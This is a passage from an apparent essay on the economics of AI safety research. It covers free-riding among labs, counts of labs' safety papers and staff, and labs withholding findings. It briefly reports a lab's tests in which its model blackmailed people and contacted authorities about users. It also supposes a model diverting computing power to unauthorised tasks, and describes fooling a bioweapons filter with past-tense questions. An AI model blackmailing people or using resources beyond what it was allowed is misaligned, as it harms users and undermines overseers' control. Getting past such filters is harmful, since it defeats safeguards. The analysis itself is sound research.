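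The number of developers also matters. Ten developers with a 1% risk each have a joint risk of 9.6%, nearly as much as the careless developer alone. Good intentions don't solve this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which each additional well-meaning but imperfectly informed actor raises the odds that someone takes a harmful step by mistake. If ten altruistic labs each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them did.

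The example also assumes that nobody can protect anyone else. Suppose a careful leader could detect and contain nine out of ten catastrophes that the careless developer would cause. The careless developer's effective risk would drop to 1% and the joint risk to 3.0%, even if the careless developer behaved no differently. Safety would then depend much more on the best contributor, and extra research at the leading lab could be the best use of money.

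How far to rely on such protection depends on how much defence costs. Varian adds an attacker to his model and compares each side's ratio of gains to costs. If the defender has the better ratio, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender has to work at full capacity and still faces attacks. A leading lab may also have to stay ahead to protect anyone, which gives it a justification for racing. When countries can't rely on others to prevent a bioterrorist attack, Barrett expects them to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

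### When one contributor gains enough to pay alone

Free-riding doesn't always leave a group with nothing. The economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* made the problem central to political science, called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay its whole cost alone. Labs A and B were a privileged group at full spillover, though A still paid for well under half of the research that would have been best for the two of them together.

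According to Barrett, someone will probably supply an all-or-nothing project if the country that benefits most would gain more than the project costs. The United States met this condition for polio vaccines. If no single country would gain that much but all of them together would, they have to coordinate, as European governments did to build the CERN physics laboratory. The two labs in the earlier example would also have to coordinate, since neither would fund the project alone. Barrett thinks such projects often go ahead because each partner can see that the whole project depends on their agreement.

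A country may not pay for a shared good even when its own benefit would exceed the whole cost. By Barrett's figures, smallpox eradication brought the United States benefits of about $150 million a year, more than the roughly $98 million in total international assistance over about ten years. Yet Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, plausibly suggests that leaders who could afford to pay for a shared good would still rather have another country do it.

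Timing can make this worse. In the two-lab model with full spillover, suppose A announces its research budget first and B is certain that A will stick to it. A then does best by announcing zero. B pays for the 36 units it wants, A uses them for free, and A's payoff is 120 instead of the 100 it gets by paying for its own research. Total research falls from 100 units to 36. With these payoffs, A will pay regardless of who moves first only if its stake is more than twice B's. Varian shows more generally that, under the sum rule, letting contributors move in turn never raises the total and can lower it. Early public commitments help with weakest-link goods but can reduce total research here.

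A leading lab probably fits Olson's description when research protects its own products, and will probably pay for such research if it is cheap, even if every competitor copies the resulting method. The description fits much less well for research on catastrophic risks, because most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

A large state is a better candidate because it has reason to count harm to its whole population, and many research projects would cost little compared with that harm. But its government has to believe in the danger, and the smallpox case suggests that even a very good bargain may not be enough. A few labs and states acting together might do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* warns that a small subgroup with enough to gain still has to solve its own collective action problem, which is harder when members feel that everyone else is getting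 away with not contributing. Members also can't punish the others by stopping work without hurting themselves.

A lab or state willing to cover the whole cost of safety also has to get others to adopt safety measures, because spending more on its own systems won't fix theirs. It can pay for their effort or give them some other reason to act. The countries behind the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

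### Will only the careful labs use it?

Some advocates of regulation argue that funding more safety research could backfire without rules to enforce its use. Careful labs would adopt the new precautions and slow down, while careless labs would ignore them and pull ahead. The careless labs would then attract more investment and use their better AI to speed up their research. The most powerful systems would end up with less careful labs than if nobody had done the safety research.

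A precaution that makes a careful lab safer can raise the overall risk if it also slows that lab down. Suppose only the leading lab's system can cause a catastrophe. The careful lab has a 60% chance of leading, with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. Otherwise a careless lab leads, and the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 4.6%. If a new precaution halves the careful lab's risk but reduces its chance of leading to below about 57%, the overall risk goes up. A small delay can outweigh the halved risk because the careful lab's risk was already low.

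The result depends heavily on how much the precaution slows the lab. Proponents of the argument concede that leading labs with quite different attitudes to safety have so far had similar capabilities. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to training that the lab would do anyway, while a long series of tests before each release could take months. *Safety tax* usually means the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe, and the objection largely doesn't apply to research that lowers it. If a method with a low safety tax also halved the careless lab's risk, the overall risk in the example would fall to about 2.8%, even if the careful lab's chance of leading dropped to 50%.

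A careless firm that builds on another company's AI still gets whatever safety the provider has built in. In Tsoy's model of a provider and its customers, the customers cut their own safety training when the provider does more, but the combined level of safety never falls as a result. The provider's safety work doesn't reach a rival that trains its own models.

A well-targeted subsidy might help when a rival is careless. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies for the computing power that developers use. If developers disagree enough about how costly safety is, a subsidy raises total safety more when it goes to the one that thinks safety is expensive. This result depends on particular assumptions, and in the same model, cheaper computing can reduce safety if more powerful systems take much more effort to make safe. A government would therefore take a considerable risk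 by simply giving computing power to its least careful lab.

A minimum standard addresses the problem more directly. Varian finds that making one party pay for every failure isn't generally enough under the weakest-link rule, because the others expect full compensation and have little reason to take care, and a lapse by any one of them is enough to bring the system down. He proposes a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below it. Everyone also then knows what level of care to expect from the others. But damages are no use after an irreversible catastrophe, so for the worst risks someone would have to enforce the standard before deployment.

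The objection is a good argument against spending everything on expensive, voluntary precautions, but a weaker one against research in general, because regulators can't require a test or safeguard that nobody has invented.

### Do safer systems remove useful warnings?

Another objection is that small, visible failures alarm governments and companies into adopting stricter rules and larger safety budgets. If better safety methods prevent those failures but leave the larger danger in place, the pressure to act fades, and the research partly replaces precautions that the failures would have prompted. People who take this view see the Hugging Face break-in as the kind of warning that can still change policy while the damage is limited.

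Suppose the risk of catastrophe in the endgame is 10%, and there is a 40% chance that a smaller accident beforehand leads to rules that halve that risk. The overall risk is then 8%. If new methods only halve the chance of the smaller accident, the overall risk rises to 9%. To lower the overall risk, they must also cut the risk of catastrophe itself by more than a ninth. That is a fairly modest requirement, but a method that only stops embarrassing failures might not meet it.

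The history of nuclear power gives the objection some support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the regime for commercial nuclear plants as reactive and warns that public pressure after a disaster could force governments to hold back the AI industry. Accidents can evidently lead to rules, although rules made in a panic may be poor. The Hugging Face break-in also drew a mixed response, which included criticism of safety restrictions. Accidents that serve as warnings also have victims, whom the 8% and 9% figures leave out.

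The two objections also weaken each other. Both could apply to some degree, but they can't both apply in full. If careless labs ignore new safety methods, their systems will go on producing warnings. If those labs adopt the methods, warnings may become rarer, but the worst developers will be safer.

The warning-sign objection doesn't apply equally to all safety research either. Evaluations and incident reports make danger more visible, and an evaluation can do so before anyone gets hurt. Work on methods for future systems may leave today's failures just as common. The objection is most serious for work that makes current products look well behaved without making their successors safer, and labs already have commercial reasons to pay for much of that work. The objection is much weaker in the endgame, because a failure that nobody can reverse leaves no time to act on the warning.

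## What labs and states put in, as far as it can be measured

If labs pay mainly for safety research that also improves their products, most of their published safety research should be of that kind. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found roughly that pattern at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It covers technical work on "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks through misuse or accidents. It includes 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on one of the companies' websites or had a first author who worked for one of them. Each paper was put in the category that fitted it best.

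Thirty-one of the papers (39%) were on human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers). Another 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can follow. Ten were on robustness, or good behaviour on unusual inputs, and nine were on safety evaluations. The other 11 covered five smaller topics. None were on multi-agent safety (the risks from AI systems interacting with each other) or control (ways to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned).

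Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main technique in the largest category, started as safety research and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation or help it meet regulations. They doubted that any of these incentives would do much for multi-agent safety, safety by design (such as systems with formal proofs of how they will behave) or model organisms, which are simple demonstrations of deception and other bad behaviour built for study. Motives are hard to infer from paper counts, though, since researchers may have written so much about human feedback because it was their most promising idea.

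A count this small can also change easily with errors or new work. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because a fault in their code had left out relevant papers. Some of the gaps they found have since started to close. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety, published in 2025, names all three labs among the organisations working on control. Control is still rare at the main machine-learning conferences, where it accounts for nine of the 2,328 safety papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026.

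### A broader definition of safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted far more papers because it covered both more institutions and more kinds of work. It compared research published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Its "safety and reliability" category covers the whole life of a product and includes policy work and problems that may appear only after release, such as bias or false medical advice. Using an OpenAI model to help sort the papers, the study found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, with 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

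Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half of it. By this count, safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues used citations to measure influence, and by this measure the companies did much better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities. But a few highly cited papers can dominate such totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI research they did include had 17,709 in total, so adding that paper could have raised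 the figure by nearly three-quarters.

Strauss and colleagues object mainly to the choice of topics. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with risks in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They blame commercial incentives and a belief that the gravest danger comes from future autonomous systems.

The complaint doesn't fit well with the idea that labs study whatever their customers notice. Customers notice invented facts, yet the companies published only about 24 papers on accuracy, the category that includes them. Labs may be doing this research but keeping it private because it is commercially valuable. If so, publication counts are least reliable for the safety work that labs have most reason to do. Strauss and colleagues may also have missed some papers, since they found these topics by searching titles and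 abstracts for keywords.

### Nine labs up to May 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers xAI, Mistral and the Chinese labs, which neither study includes. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counts research that could plausibly help avert such risks from misaligned or misused AI. It leaves out the documentation that labs publish with their models and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Zach Stein-Perlman of the monitoring project AI Lab Watch compiled the list of research up to July 2025. The institute's staff then extended it to the end of May 2026 and added five companies.

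| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three labs published 114 of the 127 papers, or about 90%. All nine labs together published 40 papers in 2024 and 41 in 2025. They published 24 in the first five months of 2026, which suggests a faster pace, but different people compiled the later entries, so some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

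The lower half of the table depends heavily on how safety research is defined. A much broader definition covers about 56,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. Under that definition, Alibaba's researchers contributed to 125 articles and Meta's to 124, while Tencent, which isn't in the index, contributed to 162. The claim that Chinese companies publish almost no safety research can therefore apply only to research on extreme risks.

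A lab can also contribute without writing papers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), which the Future of Life Institute considers useful for outside research. Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral release weights too. But Arb Research writes that the Chinese companies "don't attempt to be safe". That seems too sweeping, because the Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products, and Arb says it spent only about two hours on each entry in its review.

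### How much of a lab's research is about safety?

A large lab can publish more safety papers than a small one while devoting a smaller share of its effort to safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) therefore tried to estimate the safety share of each lab's research, using a Google model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles alone. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

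The institute counted 11 safety papers from Anthropic in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Both trends could be real if Anthropic's other publications grew even faster. But one reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

Another reader raised a problem that would be much harder to fix. Labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate what share of a lab's research is about safety. Suppose a lab runs 100 research projects, ten of them on safety. It publishes all ten, along with ten of the other 90, so safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If the lab becomes more secretive about its products and publishes only five of the 90, safety's share of its publications rises to two-thirds,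 though the lab is doing no more safety research than before.

The same problem affects comparisons between labs. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides its effort on language models.

### Staff, money and computing power

Staff numbers would measure effort better than paper counts do, but the labs disclose very little about them. The Future of Life Institute asked nine AI companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. Z.ai described its team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions, so its figure may not refer to research on extreme risks.

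Outsiders have made estimates instead. Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough one in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, or 3.4%.

Mentat points out that the figure depends on which jobs count. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, moderators and policy staff do different work. The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, presumably including salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers alone could be higher.

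Labs also vary widely around that average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures use Olson's definition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them, though each published more safety papers than OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may do more work that isn't published as papers, or its 200 may include jobs that the other labs don't count.

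Estimates for the whole field are no easier to reconcile. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical AI safety, twice its author's figure for 2022, and another 500 in non-technical work. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs in training. If both used the same definition, fewer than 100 people would be left for all other technical safety work, including interpretability and control. Arb says it counts people "in some sense", probably because the teams that do this training make models more useful as well as safer. A lab could considerably increase its reported safety headcount just by relabelling some of the people on these teams.

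Salaries may not be the main expense, because experiments on large models need expensive chips. None of the *AI Safety Index*'s 37 indicators covers a lab's total safety budget or the share of its computing power that goes to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes in its model that labs devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, and these counts can't be used to check that assumption.

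More is known about what labs give to outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to an international fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic pays for fellowships and gives researchers credits, usually worth $1,000, for using its models. The Future of Life Institute found no grant programmes for outside safety research at the other six companies.

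The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed a far larger sum, $25 billion, to curing diseases and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI didn't say in its survey answer how much will go to each cause. Resilience includes independent testing and industry standards as well as basic safety research. The commitment could be the largest contribution any lab or its owner has made, or much of it could go to medicine.

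### What countries contribute

Of the 56,000 English-language safety articles, 21% have at least one author at an American organisation and 12% have one at a Chinese organisation. Germany follows with 5%, then Britain and India with 4% each, Canada with 3%, and Australia and Japan with 2% each. Some articles don't record where their authors work, so the true shares may be higher, and counting only English-language articles probably misses some Chinese work. The United States has a larger lead among the most cited articles, with 30% to China's 16%, but China's output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States.

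Dividing by population changes the order. Australia ranks first, with about 44 articles per million people. The United States, Britain and Canada have about 35 each, and China has about five. Neither ranking is obviously fairer, because China has produced far more research for others to use than Australia has, despite producing far less per person.

These figures are also a very poor measure of government spending, because they include everything a country's companies and universities publish, whoever funded it. An article with authors in both China and the United States counts once for each country.

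Public money can reach safety research without passing through a safety institute. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers from the main conferences, only about 600 have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, lab or specialist funder. Universities and ordinary public research grants presumably pay for many of the rest. A state with a tiny safety institute might therefore support a lot of safety research, mostly outside the institute's budget. The same papers show how much the field depends on one private foundation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in ten.

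None of these counts totals the budgets of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the EU AI Office. Even a complete list of those budgets would not show how much goes to research, because these bodies may also test companies' models, write standards or enforce laws, in different proportions. Grants can also be counted twice. OpenAI's $7.5 million, for example, would appear both in a total for labs and in a total for the UK institute's programme.

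Slight evidence suggests that governments fund research the labs neglect. Arb Research lists the British and Canadian institutes among the funders of unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Delaney and colleagues had found only two papers on it from the three leading labs. But companies such as Google and Microsoft also fund unlearning, so governments and companies don't divide the work neatly.

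### Which differences are too large to be errors?

The gap between the three leading labs and the others in published research on extreme risks is very unlikely to be a counting error. OpenAI, the lowest of the three, has 28 papers, and Meta has nine. OpenAI would still be ahead of Meta if a dozen of its papers were excluded as doubtful.

Unpublished work might narrow the gap in effort between labs, but not the gap in what they have added to the safety commons. If DeepSeek has a large secret research programme, its competitors can't use the results. Paper counts are a poor guide to how much research is funded, though a better guide to how much is disclosed. Complaints about uneven investment are usually about funding but rely on evidence about disclosure.

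The evidence that a lab spends little on safety, as well as publishing little, is strongest for xAI. It has no papers in the count and reportedly has two or three safety staff. The Future of Life Institute found no grant programme and no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Secrecy could explain the lack of papers and grants, but not such a small team. The staff figure is second-hand and would be more reliable if xAI confirmed it.

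Any ranking of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI is much less certain. Anthropic is six papers ahead of Google DeepMind after more than three years, and a slightly different definition could reverse their order. Google DeepMind comes first in the broader count by Strauss and colleagues, and Finke's trends favour OpenAI.

Showing that a particular lab gives less than it should for its size is harder still. Suppose one lab has 5,000 employees, 150 of whom work on safety, and another has 500 employees, 50 of whom do. The larger lab has three times as many people working on safety, but they make up only 3% of its staff, compared with 10% at the smaller lab. Even with these staff numbers, which real comparisons usually lack, one would need to know what the work costs, how much each lab gains from the other's research, and whether a fair contribution should rise with size before calling either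 lab a free-rider.

A lab free-rides when it contributes little but benefits from safety research that others have paid for. A lab that publishes nothing and ignores everyone else's safety research may be dangerous, but it isn't free-riding. Establishing free-riding would therefore require data on which labs use the published methods, as well as which labs produce them.

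## Safety research that labs do not publish

Paper counts leave out what a lab has learned but not published. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there build safety systems but that most of their work is never published. In cases like this, the lab has already paid for the research and found something useful, so the loss comes at the third step, disclosure.

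### Why a finding stays inside a lab

Many of the reasons labs don't publish safety research are ordinary. Writing a good paper takes a lot of effort, and a team rushing to prepare the next model may not have time. Some useful work doesn't suit a paper. For example, an engineer may greatly improve a monitoring system through fifty adjustments, none of which is worth writing up on its own. *On closed-door AI safety research*, the 2025 LessWrong essay that quotes French-Owen, suggests that reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety research.

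Other findings could do harm if they became public, such as a reliable way to bypass the safeguards of a model people already use, or a method that makes models more capable as well as safer.

The remaining reasons are commercial, and the essay's author calls withholding important research for such reasons "safety hoarding". A lab that sells to businesses gains from being the only one whose models behave reliably, and it loses that advantage once competitors can copy its methods. If governments later tighten their rules, a lab with unpublished safeguards could comply while competitors were still catching up. A lab might also delay publishing until the public cares more about safety, when the paper would bring it more credit, although a competitor might publish the same finding first.

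Fear of embarrassment can also stop labs from publishing. A paper that describes a problem without solving it draws attention to a fault in the lab's product. A paper about a safeguard that works but costs too much leads people to ask why the lab doesn't use it. Withholding research on an expensive safeguard is probably more harmful, because regulators can't require something they have never heard of. The fear has some basis. One reader of the essay complained that many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had blackmailed people in tests and contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing.

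Another reader doubted that selling safety gives labs much reason to hide research on catastrophic risks. A customer bears only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe, whichever lab causes it, and so has little reason to pay extra for a lower risk. The author replied that everyday and catastrophic failures are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to tasks nobody authorised costs the customer money, and may also be showing early signs of a much worse failure.

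If both are right, withholding research for a competitive edge should be rare when the research bears only on catastrophes and more common when it also improves today's products. Labs are most eager to fund research that improves their products, and the same incentive may lead them to keep it private.

### Evidence from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Accounts conflict on how freely OpenAI publishes safety research. Leo Gao, a researcher there, says the company publishes most of its research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), though he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure, by his own account. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to that risk. According to the essay, a former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for work that described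 a problem without a solution. Gao and French-Owen may both be right, because French-Owen was writing mainly about practical work on subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons.

At the start of April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini model look bad. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports embargoes of up to six months and says the company blocked some papers altogether.

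Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a competitive edge doesn't explain. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid an exchange of damaging papers. Withholding such research is a loss to the safety commons, because rival labs are among the few organisations with the skills and computing power to check each other's models thoroughly.

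None of these accounts gives the number of safety papers affected, and the embargo covers generative AI in general. A critic of the policy in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) used an example from biology. She feared that the company would no longer release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. The Future of Life Institute's count of Google DeepMind's safety papers shows no obvious collapse since the policy change, but it can't show which results the company left out of those papers.

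In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, acknowledged to Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame but understandable. He was talking about AI research as a whole.

People at the leading labs were more relaxed, telling Albergotti that researchers change employers so quickly that the labs might as well publish. A former OpenAI employee told the LessWrong author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". But conversations and job moves spread ideas mostly among people in the same place, and the author doubts that the ideas reach labs in China. A method that spreads only this way is close to a club good, available only to labs that hire from one another.

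Anthropic's policy sounds the most open of the three. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the essay's author that Anthropic would publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025 a lead researcher there said much the same, adding that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the effort of publishing it. Both were unnamed employees describing their own company, so their statements are weak evidence of what Anthropic does when a result is commercially valuable.

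The essay's author is confident that labs keep some safety research private but is much less sure why, and accepts that harmless reasons may fully explain it. The essay also lists important work that the three labs did release, including Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles and a roughly 100-page paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety.

That caution seems right, because outsiders can't distinguish a lab that is too busy to write a paper from one that is hiding its results. Better evidence of hoarding would be a finished safety paper that a lab held back even though nobody could misuse it. The embargo is the closest example, because it delays finished papers for commercial reasons, but the reports don't identify a safety paper that it delayed.

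### Crash data at self-driving-car companies

The essay also points to a better-documented case in another industry. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why companies developing self-driving cars rarely share crash and near-crash records beyond what the law requires. In 2023, the researchers interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations, half in the traditional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology, for 50 to 90 minutes each. They then grouped the answers into themes and traced how the interviewees handled data at each stage of their work.

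Everyone Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed could see the benefits of sharing data. One complained that different companies' cars repeatedly collect the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. The usual objections also turned out to be manageable. For example, companies already blur faces in their recordings, and the researchers suspect that privacy is sometimes an excuse.

The more serious obstacle was that the data reveals how a company works. One engineer's team had realised that a cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car usually ends up lying on the ground, so it treated a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious collision. A competitor that saw the team's labelled recordings could copy the idea without doing the same work. Labels and recordings can also reveal sensor designs, unreleased prototypes, the situations in which the cars fail and who might be legally liable. One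 company employed 600 to 700 people to label its data, which helps explain why employees regard the labelled data as company property.

"Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one interviewee said. Many interviewees believed their own company led in a particular kind of data work but admitted that no company led in every kind. If they are right, each company would also learn from the others, and may be focusing more on what it would give away by sharing than on what it would gain.

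The study recruited interviewees through the researchers' personal networks, which may have favoured people willing to talk about company practices. It included only Western views and no direct observation of the work.

The parallel with AI is closest for incident reports and evaluation results. A full account of how users got past a bioweapons filter would reveal something about how the filter works and where it is weak, just as crash data does for a car. The parallel is weaker for methods, because a lab can describe inoculation prompting in a few pages without handing over its training data. Even in the car industry, Volvo let other manufacturers use its seat-belt patent for free, which revealed nothing about the rest of the car.

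The commercial pressure also differs. A company can't put a self-driving car on the road until it can show the car is safe, as the LessWrong essay points out, whereas AI labs face no such condition for chatbots. Safety knowledge is therefore worth more to a car company, relative to its other knowledge, than to an AI lab. None of the twelve interviewees used outside crash data to design their vehicles, while AI researchers build on safety methods that the leading labs have published. The study makes hoarding at AI labs more plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

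### Research that improves both safety and capability

Labs can't simply publish everything that has a safety purpose, because some safety methods can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. In its standard form, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Depending on which answers people prefer, this can train a model to refuse to give instructions for building a weapon or to write code that runs, and anyone who knows the method can use it for either purpose.

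The chatbots this method made possible brought labs revenue and led to more capabilities research. The LessWrong author thinks the overall effect on safety is very hard to judge. Another reader made the same point about scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check directly. The reader thinks it makes up a large part of the labs' safety research and is useful enough for capabilities that labs probably won't want to publish it by default.

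Whether to publish such a method depends on how much it would improve safety and how much it would bring the endgame closer. Suppose, for illustration, that publication would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points by making other labs' systems safer, and that each month of lost preparation would add half a point. Publishing would then reduce the overall risk only if it brought the endgame forward by less than four months. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and a lab that would rather keep the method private can easily choose pessimistic ones.

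The same uncertainty makes hoarding hard to detect. A lab may withhold a method because it fears that publishing it would speed up progress everywhere, or because it wants the faster progress for itself, and it can give the first reason in both cases.

### What secrecy costs

The most obvious harm from withholding safety research is that labs duplicate each other's work. Suppose the industry needs 20 safeguards and each of five labs can develop four a year. If the labs divide the list and share the results, they all have 20 after a year. A lab working in secret would need five years, and in an 18-month endgame it would develop only six. Some duplication is useful because a second team may catch the first one's mistakes, but labs that work in secret lose this benefit because they can't compare results.

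Researchers outside the labs have to guess what the labs already know. A university team may spend a year on a problem that a lab has solved but not published. It may also avoid a promising question because it wrongly assumes that the labs are working on it, and then nobody does the research. Neglected questions may be the more serious loss, because a team that repeats a lab's unpublished work can at least publish the result for everyone to use.

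The greatest harm from withholding safety research may be that other labs release systems without a safeguard that already exists. In the earlier example of two careful developers and a careless one, the joint risk of a catastrophe was 11.8%. If one careful developer finds a method that halves the risk from its own systems and keeps the method secret, the joint risk falls only to 11.3%. If all three use the method, the joint risk falls to 5.9%. More than nine-tenths of the possible reduction in risk is therefore lost when the method is kept secret, assuming that the careless developer would adopt it if it could.

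Secrecy reduces free-riding because a lab that can't copy others has to do its own research. The LessWrong author counts this as a possible advantage, since a lab with its own safety team may understand the methods better and have less capacity left for capabilities work. In the two-lab model, complete secrecy makes lab B pay for its own research but leaves it with 36 units to use instead of 100. B is therefore less safe, even though the two labs together spend more.

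### When withholding is justified

Some research should stay private, at least for a while. The clearest case is a working jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) for a powerful model already in public use. Publishing it would help attackers immediately, while users could do little to protect themselves. Early results that people could easily misread may also deserve a short delay, because a false alarm can make people less likely to believe the next warning.

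A more unusual argument against publishing research on AI misbehavior is that models trained on text about it may become more likely to misbehave. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, calls this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment". He doesn't think that people worried about AI should stop sharing their views, and he doubts that their silence would matter among the trillions of words in the training data. Labs could also filter the relevant papers out of that data.

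These arguments don't justify hiding a defect from the people it endangers. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags, according to a 2014 hearing memorandum that the LessWrong essay cites, but it took ten years to recall about 2.5 million vehicles. The company paid compensation for 124 deaths. Drivers needed the information, and no attacker could have used it. A lab that finds a serious fault in its own product may have good reason to withhold the technical details, but rarely to hide that the fault exists.

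### Four ways to disclose a finding

A lab can share only part of a finding, or share it with only some people. The table compares four ways to do this, using the example of the hypothetical bioweapons filter that users fooled by writing their questions in the past tense.

| Form of disclosure | What the lab reveals | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The exact questions, why the filter missed them and how to fix it | Everybody at once, including attackers |
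| Delayed publication | The same details, some months later | Only the lab at first, then everybody |
| Redacted publication | That rephrased questions can fool filters and how to guard against them, but not the exact questions | Everybody, but only in part |
| Private sharing | All the details, or whatever the parties agree on | Chosen labs, a government institute or an auditor |

Full publication suits methods that are hard to misuse and add little to capabilities. It lets anyone check the results and build on them, without a committee deciding who gets access.

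Delaying publication makes most sense when the lab needs time to repair something. It is much harder to defend a delay meant to protect a commercial lead, because other developers stay exposed in the meantime. In the earlier example of an 18-month endgame, a developer that adopted a method after three months removed about 42% of its danger. With a six-month embargo, it would adopt the method after nine months and remove only 25%.

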